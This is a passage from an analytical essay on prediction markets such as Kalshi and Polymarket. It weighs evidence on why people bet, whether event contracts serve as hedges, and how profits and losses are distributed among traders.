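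Lee and Yoo have somewhat better evidence from places where house prices rose, described in Newser's *The Cost of Giving Up on Home Ownership* (2025). They used transaction records from more than 500,000 Americans. As prices went up, higher-income renters who could still hope to buy cut back on non-essentials, while renters who seemed to have given up spent more on their credit cards. Households don't control local house prices, which strengthens the evidence, but rents and wages also rise in booming towns. The researchers also inferred from people's finances who had given up. Stefanie DeLuca, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, warned against reading too much into the spending, since some of it might go on children or on relatives in trouble.

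It is also unclear why people take the gamble. Lee and Yoo sometimes describe crypto as a last attempt to get a home. Elsewhere they suggest that people who have already given up take risks because they have less to lose and because welfare limits how badly things can go. The Korean survey fits the first account better, since crypto owners rated their goals as more important than non-owners rated theirs.

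Broader American data suggest that desperate renters are a small part of the crypto market. Aiello, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Who Invests in Crypto?*, analysed the transactions of millions of US households. Apart from some high-income early adopters, crypto investors resembled the general population, and most of the money came from people with high incomes.

### States that legalized sports betting

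The access explanation can be tested with a better natural experiment than any of these. After the Supreme Court's May 2018 ruling, states legalized sports betting at different times, and some never did. A household's hopes of owning a home don't change on the day its state legalizes betting. If betting then jumps there but not in states that are still waiting, easier access caused the jump, assuming the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

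Researchers have used this staggered rollout in different ways. Hollenbeck and colleagues compared the financial health of all adults in their sample, whether or not they gambled, and measured the effect of online betting separately, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*. Including non-gamblers captures harm to people who never bet, such as a gambler's spouse, but because most adults don't bet, the average effect can look small even if some people lose a great deal. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2025) followed the bank and card transactions of 230,000 households, which shows where the money for bets came from.

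After legalization, about 14 per cent of residents became bettors and spent around $700 a year on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Sports Gambling Disaster*. Spending per resident rose from less than $5 a quarter just after legalization to about $70 a quarter four years later. Since the law changed only once, the continued rise must come from something else, such as advertising, better apps, word of mouth or habit.

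Fortune's *Americans are draining stock portfolios to shovel more money into sports betting* describes a later version of the study, due to appear in the Journal of Financial Economics. It reports that households bet $1,100 more a year. That figure probably refers to households that bet, because $70 a quarter is only $280 a year.

Baker and colleagues found that each dollar bet went with about one dollar less in net investments, such as money moved into shares. Net investments fell by nearly 14 per cent after online betting became legal, according to Fortune. People did not go out less or buy fewer lottery tickets, as they might have if betting were just another entertainment. Baker told the magazine that bettors also spent more on going to matches and watching them in bars.

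Among households with low savings, credit card debt rose by about 8 per cent and the risk of overdrawing a bank account by 24 per cent, according to the Institute for Family Studies. The 2026 version of the study finds the effects concentrated among these households and frequent bettors. This is consistent with the idea that people with blocked prospects bet most heavily, but the pattern could also appear if everyone bet for the same reasons, because a $700 loss pushes a family with no savings into debt and barely affects a family with $50,000 in the bank.

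The dollar-for-dollar result is some evidence against the claim that people bet because they have given up on saving. These households were still investing, and they invested less once betting became legal. In the goals model, poorer gamblers who can no longer gamble spend the money instead, whereas the average household in this study would apparently have saved more if it could not bet.

Access also seems to have had a much larger effect than changes in people's prospects. Legalization turned about one resident in seven into a bettor, whereas losing a job raised the share of Koreans using crypto apps by 1.7 percentage points. The comparison is loose because legal betting was new, while Koreans could already use crypto apps. Job loss is also a sudden shock, and a generation's gradual loss of hope might have a larger effect. Access doesn't explain why the other six residents in seven didn't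 bet. Among bettors, 28 per cent had bought crypto at some point, compared with 13 per cent of non-bettors. Some people seem drawn to several kinds of risk, but an overlap of that size could also arise because young men are keen on both betting and crypto.

### From crypto and sportsbooks to event contracts

Each set of results applies to a different part of the prediction markets. The sports-betting studies apply most directly, since sport is about 85 per cent of trading on Kalshi and a contract on a football match gives the customer much the same experience as a bet on it. Kalshi's sports customers probably pay for their stakes out of at least some of the same parts of their budgets as sports bettors do.

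Kalshi may do more or less harm than a sportsbook. It accepts customers from age 18, when most people have very little saved, and reaches people in states without legal sportsbooks. Its fees are lower than a sportsbook's margin, but customers can lose to better-informed traders. Kalshi also competes with sportsbooks, and someone who switches hasn't taken any more money out of savings. The sports-betting estimates therefore apply mainly to people who weren't betting before.

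The Korean results apply less well to prediction markets. A crypto holder can keep a coin for years and hope that its price multiplies, whereas most event contracts settle within days. The records also begin in 2021, during a boom in crypto prices, and come from a country where an unusually large share of people trade crypto. If goals drive any of the trading on prediction markets, they most likely drive large stakes on cheap contracts and parlays.

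A direct test would need a staggered rollout of event contracts, which the United States didn't have. Kalshi's federal licence let it offer sports contracts nationwide in January 2025, so there were no states without them to use as a comparison. If courts let some states shut the exchanges out, researchers with bank records could see whether customers there go back to saving, move to a sportsbook or buy crypto.

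## Tests of the hedging explanation

Whether a customer is hedging or gambling depends on what else he stands to lose. His betting losses can't show which he is doing, because hedgers also expect to lose a little on average.

### When a losing bet is good insurance

Suppose a worker has a 10 per cent chance of losing his job this year. He will have 100 at the end of the year if he keeps it and 40 if he loses it. As in the renter's example, sums are in thousands of dollars and utility is the natural logarithm of wealth. His expected utility is 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 40, or 4.514.

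Suppose he buys 40,000 contracts at 12 cents that each pay 1 dollar if he loses his job. They cost 4.8, so he ends with 95.2 if he keeps the job and 75.2 if he doesn't, and his expected utility rises to 4.532. The contracts pay back 4 on average, so he gives up 0.8, or 800 dollars, in expectation. He is still better off, because the insured position is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 93.0, compared with 91.2 for the uninsured one. Kalshi's fee would add about 300 dollars to the cost, and the purchase would still be worthwhile. Buying that many contracts would leave him worse off only if the price rose above about 16 cents.

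A colleague with the same 100 and a perfectly safe job could place the same order on the worker's contract, which would lower her expected utility from 4.605 to 4.591. The exchange would record the two trades identically, even though the worker's is insurance and hers is a bad bet.

### Basis risk

No exchange sells a contract on one person's job. The worker knows far more about his prospects than any seller could, and he could get himself fired. Contracts on public events avoid both problems, but they may not pay out when he loses his job.

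Suppose the contract pays if national unemployment passes a certain level, again with a 10 per cent chance and at a price of 12 cents. The worker's benefit now depends on how often the contract pays out when he loses his job.

| Chance that the contract pays if he loses his job | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No contracts bought | 4.514 |
| 100% | 4.532 |
| 75% | 4.522 |
| 50% | 4.512 |
| 10% (no connection) | 4.496 |

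At 50 per cent, buying 40,000 contracts is slightly worse than buying none. He sometimes loses both the job and the stake, which leaves him with 35.2, and sometimes collects 40 when he doesn't need it. A smaller purchase of about 16,000 contracts would still help, but only a seventh as much as the perfect contract.

Real contracts have the same problem. Waterhouse VC's *The Missing Hedge Layer* (2026) describes 28 Wishes, a Los Angeles ice cream shop whose sales fall by about 20 per cent when the temperature drops below 70°F. The shop buys Kalshi contracts that settle on the reading at a weather station, so they can pay out while the shop is busy or pay nothing when cold weather keeps customers at home.

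Blanket, an AI tool that matches a business's risks to Kalshi contracts, can't always find a close match. Breen's *Blanket Aims to Bring Kalshi Prediction Market Hedging to Small Businesses* describes Blanket's example of a Denver trucking company that could lose $50,000 if diesel prices spike. The closest contract is on crude oil, and a hedge would cost $7,605 for a payout of $45,000. Blanket warns that crude doesn't track the company's diesel bill, and it publishes a list of risks for which it found no contract.

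### What hedging would look like in the trades

Most of Kalshi's trading is on sport, so hedgers are most likely to trade its other contracts, such as those on the weather. Hedgers should mostly buy early and hold until settlement, because they want the payout rather than a quick resale.

Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, looked for these habits in 1,265 Kalshi markets that settled between August 2025 and August 2026. It compared weather contracts with sports contracts and with corn futures, an established hedging market.

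| Measure | Weather | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Daily trading as a share of open interest | 0.21 | 0.315 |
| Final open interest as a share of all trading | Above 0.5 | 0.012 to 0.033 |
| Share of a contract's life before open interest reaches half its peak (contracts of 3 to 45 days) | 47% | 65% |

Corn futures scored 0.266 on the first measure, between the weather and sports contracts. Weather traders seem to buy earlier and hold longer than sports traders, as hedgers would, but an amateur forecaster who bets $20 on a cold month and waits would do the same. Thin trading could also make weather contracts hard to sell, and sports traders have a reason to sell early because a match is often nearly decided before it ends. The sample also leaves out contracts that traded for less than three days, which a shop might use to hedge against the next day's weather.

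*Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Kalshi's recession contract, which has high open interest and little daily trading, and suggests that people hold it as a hedge. They may, but speculators also have little reason to trade it every day, because news about recessions arrives slowly.

Polymarket's offshore exchange publishes each account's trades but not its owner's name. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks and found that the typical trade was worth $6.50. At 12 cents a contract, that would buy about $54 of cover. Accounts that focused on crypto typically made 59 trades over five active days, at less than $4 each. Someone hedging a Bitcoin holding would have little need to make about 12 such small trades a day.

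A direct test would need data linking people's contracts to their jobs, businesses or other assets, and no such data seem to have been published. Kalshi doesn't release account-level trading records, according to the Pew Research Center. The remaining evidence consists of statements by businesses about why they traded.

### Businesses that say they hedged

The clearest case of hedging is Tim Arrowsmith, who runs a goat-herding company in California. A state rule that let him pay herders a monthly wage expired on 30 June 2026. Without it, pay would have risen from $4,938 a month to nearly $20,000, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026). Arrowsmith paid $50,000 for contracts that would pay him $500,000 if the state didn't fix the rule by 1 October, enough to cover one herder's extra pay for about 33 months. His law firm, BCLP (2026),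 said he hoped not to collect. On 31 August the legislature voted unanimously to restore the old rule, so he was on course to lose the $50,000 and keep his business, which is the outcome a hedger would want.

Quintenz (2026), who sits on Kalshi's board, presents this trade in *Former CFTC Commissioner* as proof that prediction markets give small firms the tools of Wall Street. A Bloomberg column by Matt Levine, excerpted in skybrian's *Matt Levine on hedging goat herd business risk*, suggests the market played a smaller part. The trading firm Susquehanna researched the goat business and agreed a price with Arrowsmith, and Kalshi then listed the contract purely for that trade. Total volume when Levine wrote was about $500,476, so everyone else had traded less than $500 worth. Levine thinks the two firms used an exchange mainly for legal reasons, because US law allows only large institutional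 traders to enter such a deal elsewhere. Kalshi therefore made the hedge possible, but a dealer set the price, as an insurer would.

Some businesses use sports contracts to hedge, so sports trading isn't all gambling. Rogelberg (2026), in *Prediction markets are now 'bespoke insurance' for businesses*, reports that a group with 25 bars, several of them near the Los Angeles Dodgers' stadium, bet $60,000 that the team would miss the World Series. When the Dodgers lost, the group got back almost twice its stake. Kalshi supplied the story without naming the group, and Rogelberg doesn't say how much revenue the bars lost, so it's unclear whether the bet matched the risk. An unnamed insurer also bought contracts that could pay $3 million if Louisiana State University won the national football championship, the same sum the university would owe its coach in bonuses.

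Other firms created the risk that they hedged. The Jeffrey, a New York bar, promised to cover tabs of up to $100 if the Knicks won a basketball final, and spent $5,000 on contracts that paid $13,500 when they did. Rogelberg writes that the bar paid the tabs and also made $8,500, but that was its gain before paying the tabs. Breen lists similar promotions, including a mattress brand's offer of full refunds if a certain couple won a television dating show, for which a $2,500 position could return about $55,000. These are real hedges, but the risk they cover comes from promotions that the firms chose to run.

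The ice cream shop is harder to classify. It bets about $20 a day on the weather, or roughly $600 a month, and reports monthly profits of up to $1,500. A business that buys insurance at a realistic price should lose money on it over time. If the shop keeps winning, it is either lucky or good at forecasting, and the contracts are a second source of income.

Funds have begun to order contracts too. In April a Houston environmental hedge fund made a six-figure trade on the price of California carbon allowances, with Jump Trading on the other side, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Completes First Block Trade, Backed by Jump Trading* (2026). The fund may well have been speculating rather than hedging. DeFi Rate's *Cantor Fitzgerald Opens Kalshi Prediction Markets to Hedge Funds, Institutional Investors* reports Kalshi's claim that institutional trading grew 800 per cent in six months.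 The figure is weak evidence of hedging, because the starting volume is undisclosed and institutions also trade for profit.

The trades above with a known size could have paid out less than $5 million in total, while Kalshi's notional volume was $98 billion in October alone. Most hedgers probably never speak to a reporter, so the true total must be larger, but it would have to be thousands of times larger to explain much of the growth.

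Kalshi has good reason to publicize these cases, since hedging is its best answer to the charge that it runs a gambling business. *Kalshi partners with Blanket to help small businesses hedge against risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Kalshi's head of small-business hedging, who calls the area a "massive growth segment". Blanket's founder, Lauris Zminsky, told the same magazine that many young adults see no path to a home or a secure job and take "a lottery ticket approach towards life". Although he builds hedging software, Zminsky gives the loss-of-faith explanation here, which he applies to speculation and not to his own tool.

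Small firms can also find it hard to trade. When Kalshi emailed Gouker about hedging a late ski season in Oregon, he tried to buy contracts against the local resort opening before 6 December. There were so few offers that buying would have pushed the price well away from the displayed odds. He concluded that few local businesses would find the trades useful. Few other people want to trade a contract that closely fits one town's risk, so reducing basis risk tends to make trading harder, unless a dealer quotes a price, as Susquehanna did.

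### A simulated hedge for Bitcoin

Bitcoin should be an easier case for hedging, because many people hold it and Kalshi lists many contracts on its price. Bhaskara and Jerfy (2026), in *Public Opinion as an Option*, simulated three ways to invest $100,000 during the life of three Kalshi contracts on whether Bitcoin would reach $100,000. The simulations covered March to December 2024, November to December 2025, and January 2026.

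One simulated investor held only Bitcoin. Another also bought 1,000 No contracts at the start and kept them. A third compared Kalshi's price every hour with a probability from a modified version of Black-Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, and bought 3,000 or 5,000 contracts on whichever side looked underpriced.

| Period | Bitcoin only | Bitcoin with hourly trading |
|---|---|---|
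| 2024 | +36.23% | +38.69% |
| End of 2025 | −3.58% | −3.04% |
| January 2026 | −26.02% | −22.96% |

Bhaskara and Jerfy conclude that Kalshi contracts are useful for managing risk. Their results are less secure than this conclusion suggests, partly because the text gives different returns for the last two periods, −0.96 and −24.17 per cent. The hourly trader also wasn't really hedging, because he bought Yes whenever it looked cheap, which increased his bet on Bitcoin. He beat Bitcoin in the year it rose, when a hedge normally costs money. His extra return came from spotting mispriced contracts.

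The investor with 1,000 No contracts was hedging, but only slightly, because the contracts could pay at most $1,000 and Bitcoin's fall in January cost about $26,000. The contracts reduced the largest peak-to-trough loss that month only slightly, from 38.5 to 37.9 per cent. Buying many more would help, but a yes-or-no contract pays the same whether Bitcoin narrowly misses $100,000 or collapses.

Fees took between 17 and 25 per cent of the hourly trader's gross gains, and all the profit of an early version that made hundreds of trades. The simulation also assumes that he could always buy thousands of contracts at the displayed price.

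### Buterin's personal baskets

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and an investor in Polymarket, proposed a far more ambitious kind of hedging in February 2026. Two months earlier he had called prediction markets "healthier" than traditional ones, according to Chepkova (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Changes Stance on Prediction Markets*, but he now thought they were drifting towards sports and short-term crypto bets, which bring in money but have little lasting value for customers or society. Informed traders can win only if others lose, and he worried that platforms would "seek out traders with dumb opinions", according to Gizmodo's *This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling*.

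Under Buterin's plan, each major type of spending in each region, such as rents in one city, would have a price index and a prediction market on that index. An AI model running on the user's device would analyze their spending and pick a basket of contracts to cover a certain number of days of future expenses. If the user's rent and food became more expensive, the basket would pay more. The user could keep the rest of their wealth in shares or crypto and would no longer need dollars for stability. Gizmodo points out that this would also serve Buterin's aim of freeing crypto from reliance on the dollar.

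Several things stand in the way:

- **Data.** Somebody would have to publish trusted local price indices for many kinds of goods, and stop traders from manipulating them.
- **Counterparties.** Someone must take the other side. Landlords, who gain when rents rise, could sensibly do so, but it is less clear who would for a small town's bus fares.
- **Fit.** A city's rent index can rise while one tenant's rent stays the same. A single yes-or-no contract also can't follow a price, so each index would need many contracts at different levels.
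- **Interest.** Buterin himself had said that markets paying no interest are "very unappealing for hedging", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026), which is why he wants contracts backed by assets that earn a return.
- **Revenue.** A household that buys a basket once a year pays far less in fees than a customer who bets every evening.

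Miguel's *Kalshi Files Sportsbook Hedging Program, Partners with Game Point Capital* reports that in January 2026 Polymarket began to offer contracts on whether a city's home price index will rise or fall, using data from the company Parcl. Renters who fear that prices will outrun their savings could buy the side that pays if prices rise. Unlike gambling for a down payment, this would make their chance of buying a home more predictable. But the contract pays the same whether prices rise by 1 per cent or by 20.

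### Hedging against AI and job loss

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) counts more than 5,000 contracts about the economy on Kalshi, covering 476 events such as inflation reports, unemployment figures and recessions. But few of these contracts work well as insurance for an individual worker.

Brokers do market these contracts as hedges. *Hedging Recession Risk, Job Losses* (Torres, 2025), a commentary from Interactive Brokers, suggests contracts on US unemployment reaching 4.7 or 5.2 per cent in December 2026, priced at 9 cents and 2 cents respectively. Buying 40,000 of the 2-cent contracts would cost $800, if that many were available. But when unemployment rises from 4.5 to 5.2 per cent, only about seven more workers in every thousand are out of work. Nearly everyone who held the contract would collect without having lost a job, while people who lost their jobs when unemployment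 stayed low would get nothing.

A more popular contract pays out if the technology sector has more layoffs in 2026 than the 447,000 of 2025. According to Chepkova's *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* (2026), by April traders had put more than $30 million into it and the price implied an 83 per cent chance of a payout. A nervous programmer might well want the contract, but someone who buys it at 83 cents gains only 17 cents if it pays out. The programmer would need about 207,000 contracts, costing $172,000, to gain as much as the worker in the first example did after losing his job. People who buy at that price are more likely to be betting on the layoff figures, or trading on the news, than insuring a salary.

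Longer contracts better match the fear that AI will make workers unemployable. In June, Kalshi's prices implied a 60 per cent chance that unemployment would pass 8 per cent before 2030 and a 47 per cent chance that it would pass 9 per cent, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*. A contract bought at 47 cents can only about double the buyer's money and may tie it up for years. Shares in companies that would profit from replacing workers might be a better hedge, since they can rise many times over.

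In August the news site PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com launched regulated contracts on AI's effects on people and businesses (Webster, 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*). Companies are getting custom contracts. The Defiant reports that a large trade linked to the market for computing power was made on Polymarket, and that the crypto broker FalconX has promised to quote prices for more. A firm that rents computers for AI can find a dealer to price its risk, but a worker who fears for his job can only bet on national statistics.

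## Trade-by-trade studies: who wins and who loses

Kalshi's trade records show which side was the taker in every trade and how each contract paid out, so researchers can work out what makers and takers won or lost as groups. Kalshi's records contain no names, but Polymarket's also let researchers follow individual accounts.

### The price of a long shot

Bürgi and colleagues analysed 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. They took each contract's last price on its closing day and, where possible, on each of the ten days before, which gave them 313,972 Yes and No prices to compare with the payouts. Kalshi labels the taker in each trade. Stock market researchers usually have to guess who the taker was, and the standard method of guessing often gets 10 to 20 per cent of trades wrong.

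On average, contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60 per cent of their price, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this overpricing of unlikely outcomes and underpricing of likely ones the favourite-longshot bias.

Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 3 times in 100. Someone who buys 100 of them pays $5 and gets back $3 on average, a loss of 40 per cent. Kalshi's taker fee of 34 cents raises the loss to 44 per cent. The people on the other side pay $95 and get back $97 on average, a gain of only about 2 per cent because the same $2 is measured against a much larger stake.

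This explains why the average return on all the contracts was about −20 per cent even before fees, when traders only pass money to one another. Bürgi and colleagues gave every contract the same weight, whatever its price. Averaging the −40 and +2 per cent returns in the example gives −19 per cent, even though the two sides together lost nothing. The 20 per cent is therefore not the share of their money that Kalshi's customers lost.

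Takers lost 31.46 per cent on average after fees. Makers, who paid no fees at the time, lost 9.64 per cent. Each group held half the contracts, so takers must have lost about 30 per cent before fees, and fees added only one or two percentage points. Takers did worse mainly because they paid higher prices, but also because they bought more than half of the cheapest contracts. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6 per cent.

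Traders could profit by betting against long shots, so it is a little surprising that the bias survives. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets were too small to attract much professional money, that the profits were too risky, and that people may not have known about the bias. Their data end before Kalshi introduced parlays and before most of its growth, so the bias may have changed since.

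The size of the favorite–longshot bias on Polymarket depends heavily on how researchers weight events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar. The statistical range is wide, from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8, because a few heavily traded events dominate the total. When every event counts equally, these long shots gained 4 per cent. The bias was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sport. Long shots took only 1.2 per cent of the money paid, which limited their total loss to about $53 million.

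### Informed traders and eager buyers of Yes

A maker who leaves an offer on the exchange risks trading with someone who already knows the answer. Bartlett and O'Hara studied how makers cope with this risk, using 41.6 million Kalshi trades made up to March 2026. They compared markets about one person or firm, such as a chief executive's departure, with markets about broad outcomes, such as inflation or the price of Bitcoin. The same amount of one-sided buying moved prices further in the markets about one person or firm, and those moves rarely reversed. This suggests that more of the traders in those markets had real information.

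In theory, makers should protect themselves by widening the margin between their buying and selling prices. If a fifth of takers know that Yes will win, a maker selling Yes at 50 cents loses 50 cents to each of them, and needs a margin of 10 cents on every contract to break even. The actual margin averaged about 3 cents, yet makers earned more than twice as much per contract in the markets about one person or firm.

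| | One person or firm | Broad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in which the taker bought Yes | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| How often Yes won | 30.9% | 38.4% |
| Average overpricing of Yes | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Maker's profit per contract, before fees | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

Yes contracts are often cheap, but they are still overpriced for their chances of winning. A low win rate alone doesn't show this, since cheap contracts should lose most of the time. In markets about one person or firm, however, Yes contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents won only 37 per cent of the time. Makers in those markets lost more on a losing contract (23.13 cents) than they gained on a winning one (16.34 cents), but they won often enough to make a profit overall.

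Makers therefore earn enough from takers' preference for Yes to cover their losses to informed traders, even in a market where some traders had inside knowledge, such as the one on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The money takers lose this way may also help to pay for accurate prices. But makers' gains don't always cover their losses. In January 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Netflix executives would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. One of them said "Warner Brothers", which didn't count under the rules. Traders who realised this bought No while the Yes price was still high, and makers lost $85,407 during the call.

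Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that a trader who bet against Yes every time would have earned $9.9 million in the markets about one person or firm, compared with $4.6 million for the makers' actual mix of trades. But the profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst losses would all have come in markets where Yes won. Makers also buy Yes from takers who wrongly bet on No, which limits their losses when Yes wins.

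Makers gained about $37 million before fees across both kinds of market. This is modest for 41.6 million trades, but the main analysis leaves out sport and parlays, where most of Kalshi's customers bet.

### The half-billion-dollar estimate

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, analysed more than 400 million trades from July 2021 to 15 May 2026 for *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). It estimated that ordinary users had lost $583.5 million, including $371.6 million on sport and over $100 million on "exotics", a category made up mostly of parlays.

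The institute counted every taker as an ordinary user. This is a rough approximation, because trading firms are also takers when they accept an offer, and hobbyists are makers when they post one. Bartlett and O'Hara quote Kalshi's statement that the big institutions account for only about 5 per cent of matched bids, and that more than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals, supply the rest. The $583.5 million is a decent estimate of what takers lost, but professionals lost some of that money and amateur makers won some of it. Any profits made by professional takers would also offset part of the amateurs' losses in the total.

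The estimate is also out of date. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) suggests that customers have lost more on parlays since September 2025 than the institute estimated they lost on all types of contract over almost five years. Customers staked about $7.1 billion on parlays and lost about 8.6 per cent of it, or 14 per cent with fees. The estimated fees are consistent with Kalshi's formula, which charges 5.6 per cent of the stake on a 20-cent contract.

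According to the institute, Kalshi has acknowledged that nearly three times as many people lose money on its platform as make it. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that sportsbooks are "designed for customers to lose" and that prediction markets aren't, because an exchange earns fees whoever wins. *Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, an article in the gambling newsletter How Gambling Works, argues that a zero-sum exchange still needs losers, because skilled traders would leave without them. Poker rooms work the same way. The author, whom sportsbooks have banned for winning, also thinks that prediction markets treat skilled bettors more fairly.

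These estimates have become harder to check. The institute used data published by Dune, a company that works with Kalshi. Dune closed its public tables in May, two days after the sports business site Sportico reported that Kalshi's customers had lost $117 million on parlays that year. It now charges $40,000 for access. Dune denies any connection and told the institute that it had planned the change before the analysis came out. Kalshi still offers the raw data through a public interface, but the institute found that there is too much of it for an ordinary computer to handle.

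### How the profits are spread

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1 per cent of profitable users took 76.5 per cent of all profits. Several reports, including the Roosevelt Institute's, describe this group as the top 1 per cent of all users, which would be about 24,000 accounts. According to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, 68.8 per cent of the 2.4 million users lost money, so the group has at most about 7,500 accounts.

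Slashdot quotes a Washington Post article, based on the same research, which found that 1,200 people made $591 million, or nearly $500,000 each on average. Many of the big winners seem to be professionals whose software places thousands or millions of bets, according to FlowingData's *more people losing money in prediction markets* (2026). The 1,200 won more than ten times what all buyers of long shots lost, so most of the money must have come from people betting at ordinary prices.

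Profits are concentrated partly because some people bet far more than others. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of Polymarket accounts supplied 79.2 per cent of the money. If a few accounts place most of the money, a few accounts will make most of the profit, even if every result is luck.

Researchers can separate skill from luck by checking whether the same accounts keep winning. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) looks at groups of Polymarket contracts on whether the same event will happen by different dates. It splits each account's profit into a part from predicting whether the event would happen and a part from predicting when. Of 13,241 accounts, 7.8 per cent did well enough on timing to pass a test that 5 per cent would pass by luck. The paper estimates that between 1.4 and 3.8 per cent had skill at timing and that almost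 none had skill at predicting whether the event would happen.

The timing skill did last. Among accounts that passed the test on the earlier groups of contracts, 22.5 per cent passed again on the later ones, compared with 9 per cent of other accounts. The skilled accounts were larger and were makers in 62 per cent of their trading, compared with 36 per cent for the rest. Akey and colleagues also found that successful users tend to be makers. They found only modest persistence in monthly results, and that persistence may reflect who stays on the platform. They doubt that inside information explains the largest winners' profits.

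### How a good forecaster can lose

Even people who forecast better than the market can lose money if they size their bets badly. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Market price | Forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 cents | 64% | 10% |
| B | 10 cents | 32% | 10% |
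| C | 10 cents | 4% | 80% |

The forecast is badly wrong, but its squared errors add up to 0.92, slightly less than the 0.98 for the market prices. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, assumes that the forecast is right. Someone who followed it with $100 would bet $64 on A, $32 on B and $4 on C, and would get back $72 on average.

Gu and colleagues prove that a different rule makes money on average whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the market, provided there are enough offers near the displayed price. In its simplest form, the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, choosing No for any outcome that looks overpriced. Here the forecaster might buy 160 No contracts on A, 220 Yes contracts on B and 60 No contracts on C for a total of $108, and get back $178 on average.

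A poor forecaster can also make money. If a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, someone who thinks the chance is 90 per cent will buy Yes and gain 10 cents on average, even though their estimate is further from the truth than the market price. So profits and losses are not a reliable measure of how well someone forecasts.

The researchers tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models. Three leading models were more accurate than the market, and following the rule would have earned them 27 to 39 per cent, assuming their trades didn't move prices. The researchers also gave one model $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days, and it ended with $361. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80 to 24 per cent. The test therefore shows that the rule can work with real fees and prices, but it gives little indication of how much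 the rule would earn. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that good forecasters can win.

### Kalshi and the sportsbooks

Whether customers lose more on Kalshi than with a sportsbook depends on what one compares.

| Measure | Kalshi or prediction markets | Sportsbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on one even bet at standard prices | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Customers' losses as a share of all money staked | 1.8%, perhaps before fees | 10.1% |
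| Loss of the median customer | 8% | 5% |

The first row comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. For an event with an even chance, sportsbook customers typically risk $110 to win $100. A taker on Kalshi who buys 100 contracts at 50 cents risks $51.75, including the fee, to win $48.25. Kalshi is slightly cheaper if the 50-cent price is fair.

The second row shows the Roosevelt Institute's loss estimate as a share of the $32 billion its takers traded, alongside the share of stakes that US sportsbooks kept in 2025. The institute doesn't say whether its figure includes fees, which might add two or three percentage points. Professional takers also lower the Kalshi figure, as do customers who soon resell their contracts. The sportsbook figure includes many parlays, which have worse odds than single bets.

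The medians, which the institute took from another study, are the best guide to the typical customer because a few large accounts can't move them much. They suggest that most people do worse on prediction markets than at sportsbooks, even though a single simple bet costs less on a prediction market. The difference could come from what people buy, such as long shots and parlays, or from trading against better-informed people. Sportsbooks limit or ban customers who keep winning, while exchanges let them keep taking money from other traders.

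### What losses reveal about motive

Customers could lose like this because they want a small chance of a large win, enjoy betting, or think they know more than they do. Researchers can't easily separate these motives using trading records.

Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which everyone tries to make money but people's beliefs are a little too close to even odds. In the version that fits the data, a true chance of 3 per cent looks on average like 7 per cent, so a 5-cent contract seems like a bargain. Without this error, the model can't reproduce the results. But the model leaves out people who know the odds and buy the contract anyway, for fun or in hope of a big win, and they would make the same trades and lose just as much.

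Whether a bet makes sense can depend on how much the trader wants what the winnings would buy, and exchanges don't record that. Suppose the renter from the goals model has $210,000, the home needs a down payment of $200,000, and he considers staking $10,000 on 5-cent contracts that win 3 times in 100. Winning would leave him with $400,000. If the home adds one unit to his utility, the bet lowers his expected utility from 5.347 to 5.328, so he should refuse. If the home adds two units, the bet raises it to 5.358, so he should accept. The average loss is 40 per cent of the stake in both cases.

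Some details favour one motive over another. A No contract can also cost 5 cents, so a desire for long odds alone would not explain why buyers prefer Yes. That preference also appears at middling prices, and it fits better with optimism or the fun of hoping that something will happen. On Polymarket, long shots lost money for both new and experienced users, which counts somewhat against simple ignorance of the odds, although people can repeat a mistake for years. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that the tenth of accounts keenest on long shots made 26.6 per cent of the next month's low-price purchases and earned about the same returns as other buyers. That looks like a lasting taste for long odds, but a lasting misjudgement would produce the same habit.

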